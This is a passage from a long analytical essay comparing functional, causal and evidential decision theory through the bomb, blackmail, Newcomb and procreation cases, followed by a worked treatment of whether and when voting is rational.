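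A commenter on MacAskill's essay noticed that the case does not specify what the simulation saw. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. The simulation would take Left, so a visible bomb would mean that the predictor had made her one mistake, and an FDT agent would take Right and pay the $100 like everyone else. FDT recommends taking Left and burning only if the predictor simulated how the agent would respond to a visible bomb.

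### Judging by the odds

Abram Demski defends taking Left even then. In his comments on MacAskill's essay, he says we should judge a choice by its expected utility under the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent looks in the box. By that standard, an agent who would take Left saves $100 in all but one in a trillion trillion cases, when she faces the bomb. He compares the agent who faces the bomb to a gambler who accepts a bet at those odds and loses. Another commenter, Vaniver, says criticising her is like calling people morons for boarding a plane that crashed.

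MacAskill objected to Demski's standard with an example about sandwiches. Suppose you used to expect to prefer avocado, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus. If you go by your earlier beliefs, it seems you should order avocado. Demski replies that you use the earlier beliefs to rank policies, and "order whichever I turn out to like" ranks above "order avocado". This answers the objection, because following that policy in the sandwich shop gives the same result as ordinary learning from experience, but the two give different results in the bomb case.

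The plane analogy is less convincing. The passengers boarded before anyone knew about the crash, whereas the agent chooses after seeing the bomb. A passenger who knew that this flight would crash should not board, however safe flying is in general. The analogy does support committing in advance to take Left, if one could, but MacAskill can accept that.

Defenders of the theory have a stronger case when they attack the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs. It implies that Parfit's hitchhiker should keep her $1,000 once she reaches the city, yet many people who would never take the box with the bomb think she should pay. Vaniver adds a bet on a fair coin. You win $2 if you call it correctly and owe $1 if you don't, but the other party is a good predictor who pays only people he expects to pay when they lose. You make 50 cents per toss on average if you always pay your losses, and nothing if you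 back out of them. Yet once you have lost a toss, backing out is certain to leave you $1 better off, so paying violates the principle.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, describes a case in which everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time predicts whether you would painfully cut off your own leg thirty years after waking, and wakes you only if she expects you to do it. If waking is worth *W* to you and the leg is worth *L*, then being someone who cuts is worth 0.999(*W* − *L*) and being someone who refuses is worth 0.001*W*. FDT therefore recommends cutting unless the leg is worth at least about 99.9% as much as waking. An agent who follows this recommendation will nearly always wake and have to cut off the leg, so a defender of FDT can't dismiss the situation as improbable.

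The leg case is Parfit's hitchhiker with a greater loss and a longer delay. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay and the sleeper should keep her leg has to explain the difference. If the difference is that the hitchhiker would betray her rescuer by not paying, her reason for paying is moral and doesn't support FDT.

Some defenders say that the agent in front of the bomb can't rule out that she is the simulation, in which case taking Left does her no harm and saves the real person $100. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and that a selfish simulation wouldn't care about the real person's money. The first reply is weaker than the second, because if consciousness affects how she chooses, an unconscious simulation would be a poor guide to her choice. A commenter on MacAskill's essay who favours updateless theories grants that someone who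 cares only about whoever she turns out to be should take Right. If she is the simulation, nothing she does matters to her, and if she is real, Left will kill her. The commenter says that updateless theories can't represent this kind of selfishness, because they rank whole histories of the world without marking which person is "me". He thinks people plausibly have such values.

Part of the horror may come from the tiny probability. Another commenter points out that most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 but had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, though they run greater risks whenever they cross a road. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, an agent who always takes Left loses $10 on average, and one who always takes Right loses $100. An agent who sees the fine in Left and takes it anyway still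 loses $900 more than she had to, so the objection still applies, but taking Left no longer seems insane.

### Paying a blackmailer

In a blackmail case, FDT's verdict sounds more like common sense. The argument for refusing to pay goes as follows:

1. A blackmailer profits only if her victim pays. If he refuses and she exposes him, she also exposes herself as a blackmailer.
2. So she threatens only people she expects to pay.
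3. If she is a good judge of people, she will rarely threaten someone who would refuse.
4. A person who would refuse therefore does better on average, as long as the rare exposures cost him less than the payments he avoids.

The last step depends on the numbers. Let *p* be the probability that she judges correctly whether he would pay, *L* what exposure would cost him, and *d* what she demands. Someone who pays loses *pd* on average and someone who refuses loses (1 − *p*)*L*, so refusing is better when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *L*/*d*. If exposure costs $100,000, the thresholds are:

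| Demand | Refusing is better if the blackmailer's accuracy is above |
|---|---|
| $99,000 | 50.3% |
| $1,000 | 99.0% |
| $1 | 99.999% |

Schwarz objects to FDT's recommendation to refuse blackmail. In his example, a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 and will otherwise reveal something that would ruin you. She is extremely reliable, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay. You know you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing sends no useful signal to anyone. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay, since you already face the threat and can't choose not to face it. He also finds it odd that FDT evaluates a refusal mainly by looking at scenarios in which there is no threat to refuse.

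A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that FDT does recommend paying $1 to a blackmailer who makes enough mistakes. This is true, as the table shows, but Schwarz's objection only requires a blackmailer who makes fewer. He concedes that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their verdict from premises the other side accepts.

Schwarz also suggests that pride can discourage blackmailers. A man with enough pride might prefer ruining both himself and the blackmailer to submitting. Refusing then has better consequences by his own values, so he refuses even if he follows CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this leaves him alone. Schwarz says that if he were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cared about what happened to others. One commenter objected that this confuses an agent's goals with her strategy for achieving them. The proposal also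 doesn't help a man who has no such pride and only wants to minimise his losses, and who, on Schwarz's view, should pay.

The reasoning that protects an FDT agent from threats can also cost him money. In an example that Schwarz worked out with a commenter, Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog, and a few days later she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that she paid $20 instead of $10 only because she had been reading about FDT and was amused to work out that it would recommend returning the $9. An FDT agent returns the $9, because he would rather have $11 than $10. Most people would keep the $20. FDT has Fred pay Alice but refuse a blackmailer, because Alice was generous in the expectation that he would pay, while the same expectation leads a blackmailer to make threats.

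### A father who faced the same choice

In Schwarz's procreation case, which involves no predictor, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well not exist. He would rather have a miserable life than none, so FDT recommends having them.

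Suppose he values not existing at 0, a miserable life at 30 and a good life at 100, and let *k* be the probability that his father's choice came from the same function as his. Having children is worth 30 to him and not having them is worth 100(1 − *k*), so he should have them if *k* is above 0.7. A CDT agent with the same father stays childless and has a life worth 100.

Commenters answered that the story is impossible. The father would have had a reason to have children only if his own existence had depended on the same choice, and so would the grandfather. Eventually there must be an ancestor whose existence didn't depend on it, and he would have stayed childless, ending the family. Schwarz replied that he had only said the man has *reason to believe* this about his father. People can reasonably believe false things, and CDT and EDT both give straightforward advice to someone with this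 belief.

FDT is often defended on the grounds that its agents do well because predictors, drivers and blackmailers respond to the kind of agent they are. The case fits this defence poorly, because the father didn't respond to anything about his son. An engineer who wanted the son to have a good life, and could choose his decision theory, would give him CDT. Defenders can still reply that FDT links the two choices only if father and son run the same function on the same input, and deny that they do. For most families that denial seems reasonable.

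### Good dispositions and good acts

Most academic critics accept that someone can benefit from being the kind of person who refuses blackmailers, but they deny that this makes refusing rational. MacAskill illustrates the difference with chess, where checkmating your opponent's king is what counts as winning, and rules such as not bringing your queen out too early help you do it. He says that CDT and EDT are meant to define the right act, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mostly seem to ask which decision procedure would serve an agent best over her life. If so, the theories aren't really rivals, because they address different questions.

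He suggests a view he calls Global CDT, on which we assess everything by its causal effects, including acts, characters and rules. On this view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma may be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, because other people can often tell what you are like and will treat you accordingly. Such a person would act irrationally because of a disposition that was rational for her to have. Bentham's Bulldog draws the same distinction. He grants that something like FDT might describe the dispositions we should want, but denies that decision theory is about dispositions.

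Yudkowsky and Soares find this division strange. They ask us to imagine parents hiding textbooks on the correct theory of rationality from their children, in case the children follow it and do worse in life. MacAskill replies that the theory he would want his daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow anything else. He also thinks the best procedure for a human would be a collection of rough rules, unlike any of the three theories.

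Demski replies that good procedures should lead to good policies, and good policies to good acts. If the best possible procedure leads you to an act, he thinks it makes little sense to call the act a mistake. This is attractive, but it assumes the link between good procedures and good acts that MacAskill denies. A causal theorist can consistently say that someone was lucky to be stubborn and that her stubbornness has now led her to do something foolish.

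### Who ends up richer

The main argument for FDT is that its agents win more, so it matters how we count. Suppose 100 FDT agents and 100 CDT agents face the transparent boxes. The predictor fills box B only for agents she expects to leave the $1,000, and she is right about 99 in each group.

| | When box B is full | When box B is empty | Average for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agents | $1,000,000 each (99 agents) | $1,000 (1 agent) | $990,010 |
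| CDT agents | $1,001,000 (1 agent) | $1,000 each (99 agents) | $11,000 |

Schwarz thinks a decision theory should be judged by how well it does in each situation, no matter how the agent got there. On that test, selfish CDT agents usually do better. For example, CDT agents do better among agents who see a full box, and everyone does equally well among those who see an empty one. FDT agents are still far richer on average, because nearly all of them see a full box. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his test is right.

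Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems. Roughly, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves, or would behave, in the problem at hand. Without such a restriction, any theory could win. For example, agents who follow alphabetical decision theory, choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet, would do very well if a predictor rewarded them for following it and punished everyone else. Similarly, followers of FDT would lose whatever they did if someone punished them for following FDT, but followers of any other theory could be punished in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the predictor doesn't care how an agent reaches her decision. A CDT agent could therefore have had the million by predictably taking one box.

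Bentham's Bulldog thinks Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way. He imagines someone who offers a million dollars to people who *would* take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so that CDT agents are now the ones who get rich. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, calls this Newcomb's Revenge and pairs it with the reverse case, Newcomb's Apology, in which the million goes to people who would take one box. In both cases, the agent can also take a sure $1,000 without affecting the prize.

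| | FDT agent gets | CDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| A prize for CDT agents by name | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| A prize for FDT agents by name | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If we give the Revenge and the Apology equal weight, they cancel out, and so do the two prizes that go to agents by name. That leaves Newcomb's problem, where FDT wins. But the equal weights are an assumption. If we learned that one kind of predictor was more common than the other, the problems would no longer cancel out.

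The reply also argues that FDT loses in the Revenge only because someone deceives the simulated agent, who thinks she is in the ordinary Newcomb problem. If she knew she might be in a simulation for the Revenge, she would take both boxes and win $1,001,000. A discussion in the comments brought out a drawback of this defence. Suppose an FDT agent faces a Newcomb problem with $1,000 in the opaque box, and thinks she may be in a simulation that decides whether someone gets a billion dollars for taking both boxes. She will then take both boxes. So FDT gives no answer to a Newcomb problem until we specify which other problems might depend on that answer.

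The symmetry argument also can't persuade a causal theorist who thinks Newcomb's problem is unfair. Schwarz points out that whether a problem counts as fair varies with the meaning of "depends". For a causal theorist, the outcome in Newcomb's problem depends partly on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control. For an evidential theorist, outcomes depend on acts in a different sense, and EDT does best in problems that are fair in that sense. Schwarz can see a reading of "fair" on which FDT wins many fair problems, but he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have tailored that reading to their theory.

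Bentham's Bulldog goes too far when he adds that EDT agents do best in the smoking lesion problem because they smoke less and so tend to be healthier. This would be true only if people with the lesion were less likely to follow EDT. If the lesion is equally common among followers of every theory, EDT agents get cancer as often as anyone else and miss the pleasure of smoking.

Two-boxing can also be defended without appealing to who gets rich. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends CDT with a series of realistic problems. The second is a smoking lesion problem in which the lesion affects people's decision rules, the third is a Newcomb problem in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone, and the fourth is the standard Newcomb problem. Anyone who accepts CDT's answer to the first problem but rejects it by the fourth has to say where it goes wrong. An FDT agent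 can say that it goes wrong as soon as a prediction depends on her own decision function. But she has then only identified the step she objects to, and a causal theorist will ask why this kind of dependence should matter once the boxes are in front of her.

### What a CDT agent would turn into

Defenders also argue that CDT undermines itself. A CDT agent who expects to meet predictors would commit to one-boxing, or rewrite her own decision procedure, if she could. Demski concludes that CDT agents would choose FDT over their own theory for many future problems, whereas FDT agents would keep theirs.

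However, a CDT agent wouldn't turn herself into an FDT agent. She rewrites herself for the causal effects, and a rewrite at noon can affect only predictions made after noon. Her new self will take one box if the predictor examines her at one o'clock, but both boxes if he examined her at eleven that morning. She will also defect against a twin who split off from her before noon, since nothing she does at noon affects him. Yudkowsky accepts this and calls the result "Son-of-CDT".

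He thinks this agent would still be vulnerable. Suppose it has to divide $10 with an FDT-like agent, who can refuse the division and leave both with nothing. If the FDT-like agent predictably refuses anything less than $9.99, a CDT agent offers $9.99 and keeps a cent. It might build a tougher successor, but it sees no gain in that if it expects the opponent to refuse the successor's offers too. A critic has asked how the opponent would know which agents a CDT agent had built, since a successor could hide its origins. Neither side has shown how such a contest would go.

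The argument from self-modification shows that CDT agents would sometimes want to stop following CDT, but this doesn't refute CDT. If someone offered a fortune for taking a pill that causes irrationality, a rational person might well take it. FDT isn't entirely stable either, since the guard and the inmate who follow equation 4 would both have preferred to choose whole policies.

### FDT as a theory of commitment

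A July 2026 proposal tries to end the dispute by treating FDT as a theory of commitment instead of a theory of rational decision. Both sides accept that it would be good to bind yourself now to refuse blackmailers, if you can do it before any of them assess you. The proposal extends this to every situation by having you commit now to act as it would have been good to have committed to act. FDT then describes what this general commitment covers. Taking the bomb can still be irrational under decision theory, while commitment theory explains why you should make yourself someone who would take it.

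This makes the verdict easier to understand, because a person who takes Left is keeping a commitment to her earlier self, as someone does in a small way when she gets up early because she resolved to the night before. She doesn't have to believe that she is changing the past or helping people in other branches. The proposal leaves open whether anyone could keep such a commitment in front of a real bomb. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* doubts that people can bind themselves at all, since someone who resolves to wash the dishes tomorrow will still have to decide tomorrow whether to wash them.

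There is also a gap in the argument for making the commitment. A CDT agent has a causal reason to bind herself only with respect to future predictions, so she has reason to adopt only Son-of-CDT. The proposal's reply is that nobody has yet predicted any of us accurately enough for the difference to matter. This may be true of predictors, but it doesn't cover twins. An agent who works out the effects of her commitments causally will still defect against a twin who made his commitments separately, as the updateless causal theorist does. Under the proposal, this is a separate question about what depends on what. The proposal therefore recasts only the updateless half of FDT, though that is the half most critics of the bomb verdict object to.

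### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides can accept every number in the table of 200 agents and still disagree about which of those numbers "rational" should refer to in the transparent boxes problem. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* suggested that CDT is about which act is most rational in a particular situation, while FDT is about which decision algorithm is most rational across all situations. Another replied that people argue about which choices make sense but agree about which outcomes are good, since nobody wants to die in the desert. He added that if being "rational" can differ from getting what you want, it may be the wrong word to argue over. The first commenter then asked whether he meant the outcomes of a single decision or those of having the algorithm.

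Bentham's Bulldog believes that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. He had counted Levinstein as an exception, but corrected himself after learning that Levinstein doesn't accept it either. Near-unanimity among specialists is good evidence about which acts are rational in the specialists' sense, but weaker evidence about which agents would end up better off, since MacAskill, Schwarz and Bentham's Bulldog all accept that dispositions like those FDT recommends can benefit the agents who have them.

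The dispute is about more than words, though. The last person in the universe still has to take one of the boxes, and having separate words for the best act and the best algorithm doesn't settle which one she should take. She has to decide whether the bomb in front of her matters more than the policy she would have chosen before she saw it.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used "rational" in the same way. They concern how accurate real blackmailers' predictions are, whether Son-of-CDT would lose its money to FDT-like agents, and how often anyone's prediction of us depends on how we decide. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* takes such predictions to be common, since an employer may hire only people she expects to work hard when nobody is watching. But Schwarz thinks Newcomb problems practically never arise in worlds like ours.

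In a later discussion under his post, however, Schwarz came across one that looked fairly easy to set up. Three pilots with the same data decide by majority vote whether to fly on or divert, and there is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have affected one of them. One pilot's vote changes the result only if the other two disagree, which would suggest that something was wrong and that diverting was safer. Each CDT pilot therefore seems to have reason to vote to divert, and the plane never reaches its destination. Schwarz's intuition was that they should vote to fly on, as EDT recommends, and he called the case perplexing.

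## Voting as a test of whether people can apply the theory

Someone deciding whether to vote in a local election knows much less about her neighbours than Schwarz's three pilots know about each other, since the pilots know how many of them there are and that they all have the same data. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless count elections among FDT's successes. The LessWrong poster with a background in economics, whose criticism prompted the looting comment, thinks elections show how hard the theory is to apply.

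### What FDT's authors say about voting

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents "form successful voting coalitions in elections" and don't have to regard voting as irrational. In their example, an agent can pay $1,000 to get into a voting booth, and she receives $1,000,000 if she and nine others all vote. If all ten know that they all follow FDT, they all pay and vote, for the same reason that twins cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

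Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten CDT agents who knew one another's theory would stay away unless they were already convinced that the others would vote, but a CDT agent doesn't need to be convinced. She should vote if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that the other nine all will. If she thinks they decide independently, it is enough for each to be about 47% likely to vote. So ten CDT agents could all vote or all stay away, depending on what they expect of one another. FDT gives agents a reason to expect the better outcome.

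Elections are harder because some people want the other result, one missing vote rarely matters, and few voters know how the rest reason. In *'Rationality' of voting in elections*, Yudkowsky discusses a more realistic case, in which Kang got 50,220 votes at the last election and Kodos got 50,833. A Kang supporter is now deciding whether to spend an hour reading about the candidates and another hour driving to the polls. Under CDT, she should not, unless she enjoys doing her civic duty, because one more vote for Kang is very unlikely to change the winner. Logical decision theory (LDT), the family to which FDT belongs, treats her as deciding for everyone whose reasoning is similar enough to hers, so she should weigh the costs of the whole group voting against the consequences. Kodos won by 613 votes, so 614 Kang supporters who stayed at home could together have changed the result.

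Yudkowsky thinks voting may still be irrational if the election won't be close, the group is too small, or the candidates are very similar.

Yudkowsky also thinks CDT gives a strange picture of who is responsible for a result. In *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, he compares two elections. Under CDT, if Kang wins by 8,001 votes to 8,000, each of his voters swung the whole election, but if he wins by 8,003 to 8,000, nobody's vote made any difference. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* suggests giving the credit to groups instead. Suppose a million people vote, the result is worth $1 billion, and the winner leads by 3%, or 30,000 votes. A voter who had the same reasons as 50,000 others can say that together they produced the $1 billion benefit, or about $20,000 each.

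This is a weak argument for FDT. People vote before they know the margin, so a causal theorist cares about the chance that a vote will be decisive. A one-in-a-million chance of producing $1 billion is worth $1,000 in advance, even if the vote turns out to make no difference. Groups can also claim too much credit. If the winner needed the votes of both of two separate groups of 50,000, each group can claim credit for the whole $1 billion.

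### The causal calculation

In the LessWrong poster's example, 1,001 people are voting, and one of them prefers Kang. She thinks that without her vote there is a 59.999% chance that Kang wins, a 40% chance that Kodos wins, and a 0.001% chance of a tie, which could then go either way. Her vote turns a tie into a win for Kang, so it raises his chance of winning by half of 0.001%. Let *B* be how much better a Kang victory would be for her than a Kodos victory, and *T* what it costs her to vote. She should vote if:

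0.000005 × B > T, or B > 200,000 × T

If voting takes $20 worth of her time, a Kang victory has to be worth more than $4 million to her.

The poster doesn't conclude that voters are irrational. People also value voting itself, because they care about civic duty or like others to see that they have voted. If *E* is the value of all this to her, she should vote if:

E + 0.000005 × B > T

Suppose a Kang victory is worth $10,000 to her. Her chance of bringing it about is worth only 5 cents, so she should vote if *E* is above $19.95. The new term changes the answer, but it also makes the election result almost irrelevant to her decision. Someone who gets $25 worth of satisfaction from voting should vote even if she is certain that Kang will lose.

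The poster likes this model because its advice is simple and campaigns could use it too. To increase turnout, a campaign can offer lifts to the polls, which lowers *T*, or hand out "I voted" stickers, which raises *E*. But the model takes *E* as given, so it doesn't help a voter who wonders whether she *ought* to care about voting.

In a national election, *E* has to account for even more of the reason to vote. In *Why vote?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2005) puts the chance of deciding a US presidential election at 1 in 10 million at best. For a voter who values the result at $10,000, the chance of deciding it is then worth a tenth of a cent on average. He says the usual explanation of why about half of Americans vote anyway is that they enjoy it.

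The causal calculation also depends on assumptions about the forecast. *casting the decisive vote* calculates the chance of a tie from the forecast of each candidate's vote share, assuming the forecast has a single peak. The poster's numbers don't fit that assumption. Kodos could win with anything from 501 to 1,000 of the other votes. These 500 outcomes have a combined probability of 40%, an average of 0.08% each. With a single peak, a tie must be at least that likely, because it lies between Kodos's possible wins and Kang's. The threshold then falls from 200,000 to at most 2,500. If the other 1,000 voters were tossing fair coins, a tie would have a 2.5% chance and the threshold would be about 80.

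This doesn't affect the poster's general argument, since ties are very unlikely in large elections. But it shows that a causal voter can be wrong by a factor of 80 or more before she considers anyone else's reasoning.

### The same calculation for a group

The poster says that an FDT voter would need many more assumptions before she could start to calculate. She does need more assumptions, but the calculation is short. Neither the poster nor Yudkowsky writes it out.

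Suppose *k* Kang supporters, including her, all vote or all stay at home because their choices depend on the same function. Suppose also that every possible close margin among the remaining voters has the same 0.001% probability as the tie in the poster's example. If *k* is 100, there are 901 remaining voters, so the margin between the candidates must be an odd number. The group changes the result if Kodos leads by 1, 3, 5 or any other odd number up to 99. These 50 margins have a combined probability of 0.05%, so the group raises Kang's chance of winning by 100 times as much as a single voter does. In general:

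k × 0.000005 × B > T, or B > (200,000 / k) × T

For a group of 100, the threshold is 2,000. A voter whose time is worth $20 should vote if a Kang victory is worth more than $40,000 to her, which is still a lot but far less than $4 million.

This formula counts only her own cost. Yudkowsky says that she should weigh the whole group's costs, which are *k* × *T* if voting costs everyone the same. *k* then appears on both sides of the formula and cancels out, so the threshold returns to 200,000 and belonging to a group of 100 makes no difference.

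The answer depends on whose costs and whose benefits she includes. The table gives the number of times *T* that a Kang victory has to be worth to each member of the group:

| Size of group | Her own cost and benefit | The group's costs, her own benefit | The group's costs and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 200,000 | 2,000 |

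FDT maximises the agent's own utility, so a selfish FDT voter ignores what voting costs the other 99. If she cares about their costs, she presumably cares about their benefits too. The middle column is hard to justify because it counts everyone's costs but only one person's benefit. Yudkowsky probably doesn't intend this calculation, since the $1 billion in Arbital's example is the value of the result to society.

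That example also has a problem if the voter gives everyone in the town equal weight. Suppose a Kang victory is worth *S* to the town. If she follows CDT, she should vote if 0.000005 × *S* is greater than *T*. If she follows FDT, she should vote if *k* × 0.000005 × *S* is greater than *k* × *T*, which is the same condition. FDT makes a difference to an impartial voter only if the effect of a group's votes grows faster than their number. That is true of the ten voters in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, because nine votes achieve nothing without the tenth. It could also be true of a very large group in the poster's election, because the poster's numbers are consistent only if results well away from a tie are far more likely than a tie.

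### Who is in the group

To use the formula, a voter has to know *k*, which is easily confused with the number of people who tend to vote when she does. In *Newcomb's Paradox of Voting*, Shevlin imagines forecasters who find a single voter whose turnout predicts the winner in 99% of simulations and past elections, with the Yellow Party winning when she votes and the Purple Party winning when she stays at home. Their models use everything from her education and personality to her hair colour and star sign.

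If a voter supports the Yellow Party and doesn't yet know how many others have voted, her voting would be very good news about turnout among people like her, so an EDT agent votes. An FDT agent first asks why the others' turnout matches hers. If millions of people like her stay at home when it rains, the rain explains the match, and her decision could still determine only her own vote (*k* = 1).

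Similar reasoning about whether to vote doesn't imply similar political views either. Suppose 100 people decide whether to vote in the same way, but 55 of them prefer Kang and 45 prefer Kodos. If they all vote, Kang gains only 10 votes on Kodos, and the threshold for a selfish Kang supporter is 20,000 instead of 2,000. If 45 prefer Kang and 55 prefer Kodos, she should stay at home even if voting is no trouble for her, because if the whole group votes, Kodos gains 10 votes on Kang. Yudkowsky suggests that she may be making two decisions, whether to vote, which she shares with a large group, and whom to vote for, which she shares with a smaller group. He leaves open how to combine them.

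The members of a group may also have different costs. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that they share a threshold, such as "vote if it costs you less than $20", with some random variation. Suppose 100 Kang supporters share such a rule and their costs are spread evenly between $0 and $100. Raising the threshold from $20 to $40 brings out only the 20 people whose costs fall between those amounts. Another 20 would have voted anyway, and 60 still stay at home. So *k* should be 20, even though all 100 people use the same rule.

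Finally, hardly any voters have heard of FDT. The poster imagines an FDT agent who knows a handful of others, most of whom have said they won't vote. She could conclude either that her group is tiny or that it has already decided to stay at home. If the others run her function on the same input, she will reach the same answer they did, so if she votes, at least some of them weren't doing so. Yudkowsky raises the same worry about small numbers, but suggests that learning about LDT might only remove the objection that a single vote is pointless. The voter would then belong with the many people who vote for ordinary reasons and have never heard the objection. This would make *k* much larger, but it isn't obvious that someone who has just calculated a threshold of 2,000 is reasoning like someone who votes out of habit.

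### Trying to measure it

Arbital looks for evidence about the size of such groups in a game that Hofstadter ran by post with twenty friends. Each friend chose once, without talking to the others. Cooperators got $3 from every other cooperator and nothing from defectors. Defectors got $5 from every cooperator and $1 from every other defector. Each would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. The first seven replies included five defections and two cooperations, and Hofstadter wondered whether to expect about 14 defections and 6 cooperations in total. That was the final split, though Arbital reverses the two numbers. Arbital infers that each of the first seven players could have thought of about two of the other thirteen as going along with her choice.

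Even if that were right, it wouldn't have been enough to make cooperating worthwhile. If *k* players choose together and *c* of the others cooperate, each of the *k* gets 3(*k* − 1 + *c*) by cooperating and 19 + 4*c* by defecting, so cooperating can be better only if *k* is at least eight.

The inference is also doubtful, because Hofstadter would have expected the same numbers if each friend had independently tossed a weighted coin that came up "defect" 70% of the time. Early replies predict later ones whenever the players come from the same population, but we can't tell from them how many players would have chosen differently if one player's reasoning had reached a different conclusion.

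Fluctuations in turnout are slightly better evidence. If 1,000 Kang supporters each have an independent 60% chance of voting, their turnout will typically vary by about 15 votes between elections. If they decide in blocks of 100, it will vary by about 155. *Voting is like donating thousands of dollars to charity* points out that real voters' decisions do cluster. But a scandal or a storm could cause swings of 155 votes even if nobody shared a decision function, and a block that always votes would cause no swings.

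The two theories differ in how much data can help voters apply them. The same post cites a 1998 study by Gelman, King and Boscardin, who simulated US presidential elections and found that the chance of a decisive vote was close to 1 in 10 million in most states. An FDT voter would need a comparable estimate of *k*, and the poster is right that nobody has shown how to produce one.

### Using the polls without counting people twice

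Even a voter who knew *k* could misuse the polls, because the forecast already includes her group. Suppose polls predict that the 1,000 other voters will split 520 to 480 in Kang's favour, and that 99 of his 520 supporters share her decision function. She should subtract those 99, which leaves Kang behind 421 to 480, and then add her group's votes. Kang wins 521 to 480 if all 100 members vote, and loses if they all stay at home.

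If she forgets to subtract the 99 from the forecast, she compares 620 to 480 with 520 to 480 and concludes that Kang would win without her group. The same mistake can make a lost election look winnable. If the forecast is 475 to 525 and already includes the 99, adding 100 more seems to give Kang a 575 to 525 win. In fact he loses 476 to 525 even if the whole group votes.

She can easily correct for this if she knows which people in the forecast share her function. A poll that asks whom people support and how likely they are to vote doesn't provide that information.

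### Known odds and like-minded groups

The first of the poster's two further objections is that FDT requires a voter to ignore odds she knows to be accurate. The day before an election, she can't change how anyone else will behave. If the polls reliably predict that behaviour, it seems strange to choose as if it could be different.

One reply is that the polls partly forecast what people like her will do. Kang leads 520 to 480 only because the pollsters expect 99 people who share her reasoning to vote. If that reasoning led people to stay at home, competent pollsters would have published a different forecast. She can believe the published odds and still use other odds when she imagines choosing differently, as an FDT agent does in Newcomb's problem.

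Yudkowsky compares knowing how similar people have voted to seeing inside a transparent box. An EDT agent who has seen past turnout figures, or heard a friend say that he has voted, learns little more about similar voters from her own choice, so Yudkowsky expects EDT to give her a much weaker reason to vote than LDT does. An FDT agent still counts the similar voters, but this reasoning will satisfy only people who already accept the updateless part of FDT. It is also more convincing for public polls, which everyone in the group has seen, than for private knowledge. If one voter alone knows that the other 99 have already voted, she faces a different input from theirs. Under equation 4, her output for that input needn't affect what they did, and *k* falls to 1.

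The second objection is that FDT favours large groups of like-minded people. A selfish voter who shares her reasoning with 99 other Kang supporters has a threshold of 2,000, while a voter with the same costs and stake in the result, but whose reasoning nobody shares, has a threshold of 200,000. The poster finds this factional and thinks it gives unusual people a reason not to vote.

But unusual people have the same reason to vote under FDT as under CDT. FDT only adds a reason for people whose decisions match those of others. For impartial voters, the size of the group cancels out unless its votes together achieve more than their number alone would suggest. The remaining objection is that selfish people in large groups have more reason to vote than selfish people who decide unlike anyone else. This seems a plausible claim about what groups can achieve, and it doesn't imply that their interests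 deserve more weight.

### Rough rules for a voter

Before turning to FDT, a voter can check whether the expected benefit of her vote already justifies voting. Gelman (2012), in *why it can be rational to vote*, argues that voting makes sense for people who care about others, because a decisive vote would affect so many of them. Suppose the better president would be worth an average of $100 to each of 300 million people. A 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election is then worth $3,000. *Voting is like donating thousands of dollars to charity* adds a discount for the possibility of choosing the wrong candidate. If she is only 55% sure which is better, her vote has a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of doing equal harm, so she should multiply by 0.1, which gives $300. If voting costs her less than that, as it does most people, she doesn't need FDT to justify it.

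If she cares only about her own gain, she can ask how large her group would have to be instead of trying to measure it. From the formula above, the smallest group that makes voting worthwhile is:

k = 200,000 × T / B

If voting costs her $20 and a Kang victory is worth $20,000 to her, she needs a group of 200. That is a fifth of the electorate in the poster's example, so she should probably stay at home unless she values voting for its own sake. If a Kang victory is worth $400,000 to her, she needs a group of only 10, which is much more plausible. She can often tell that *k* is well above or well below the required number without knowing the value of *k*.

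To judge which side of the line she is on, she can state her reason for staying at home and ask how many of Kang's other supporters would act on it. "My daughter is ill" applies to few people on any given day, whereas "One vote never matters" applies to everyone and could keep many of Kang's supporters at home if they found it convincing. This test is more careful than the familiar question "What if everybody did that?" because she considers only people who would act on the same reason. She also has to be honest, since she could always add a detail that makes her reason look unique.

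These rules make FDT modestly useful as practical advice. They can keep a voter from dismissing her vote too quickly, and they can show when even a generous guess about *k* wouldn't justify the trip. But they can't give a reliable answer when the group needed to justify voting is about as large as the group she might plausibly belong to.

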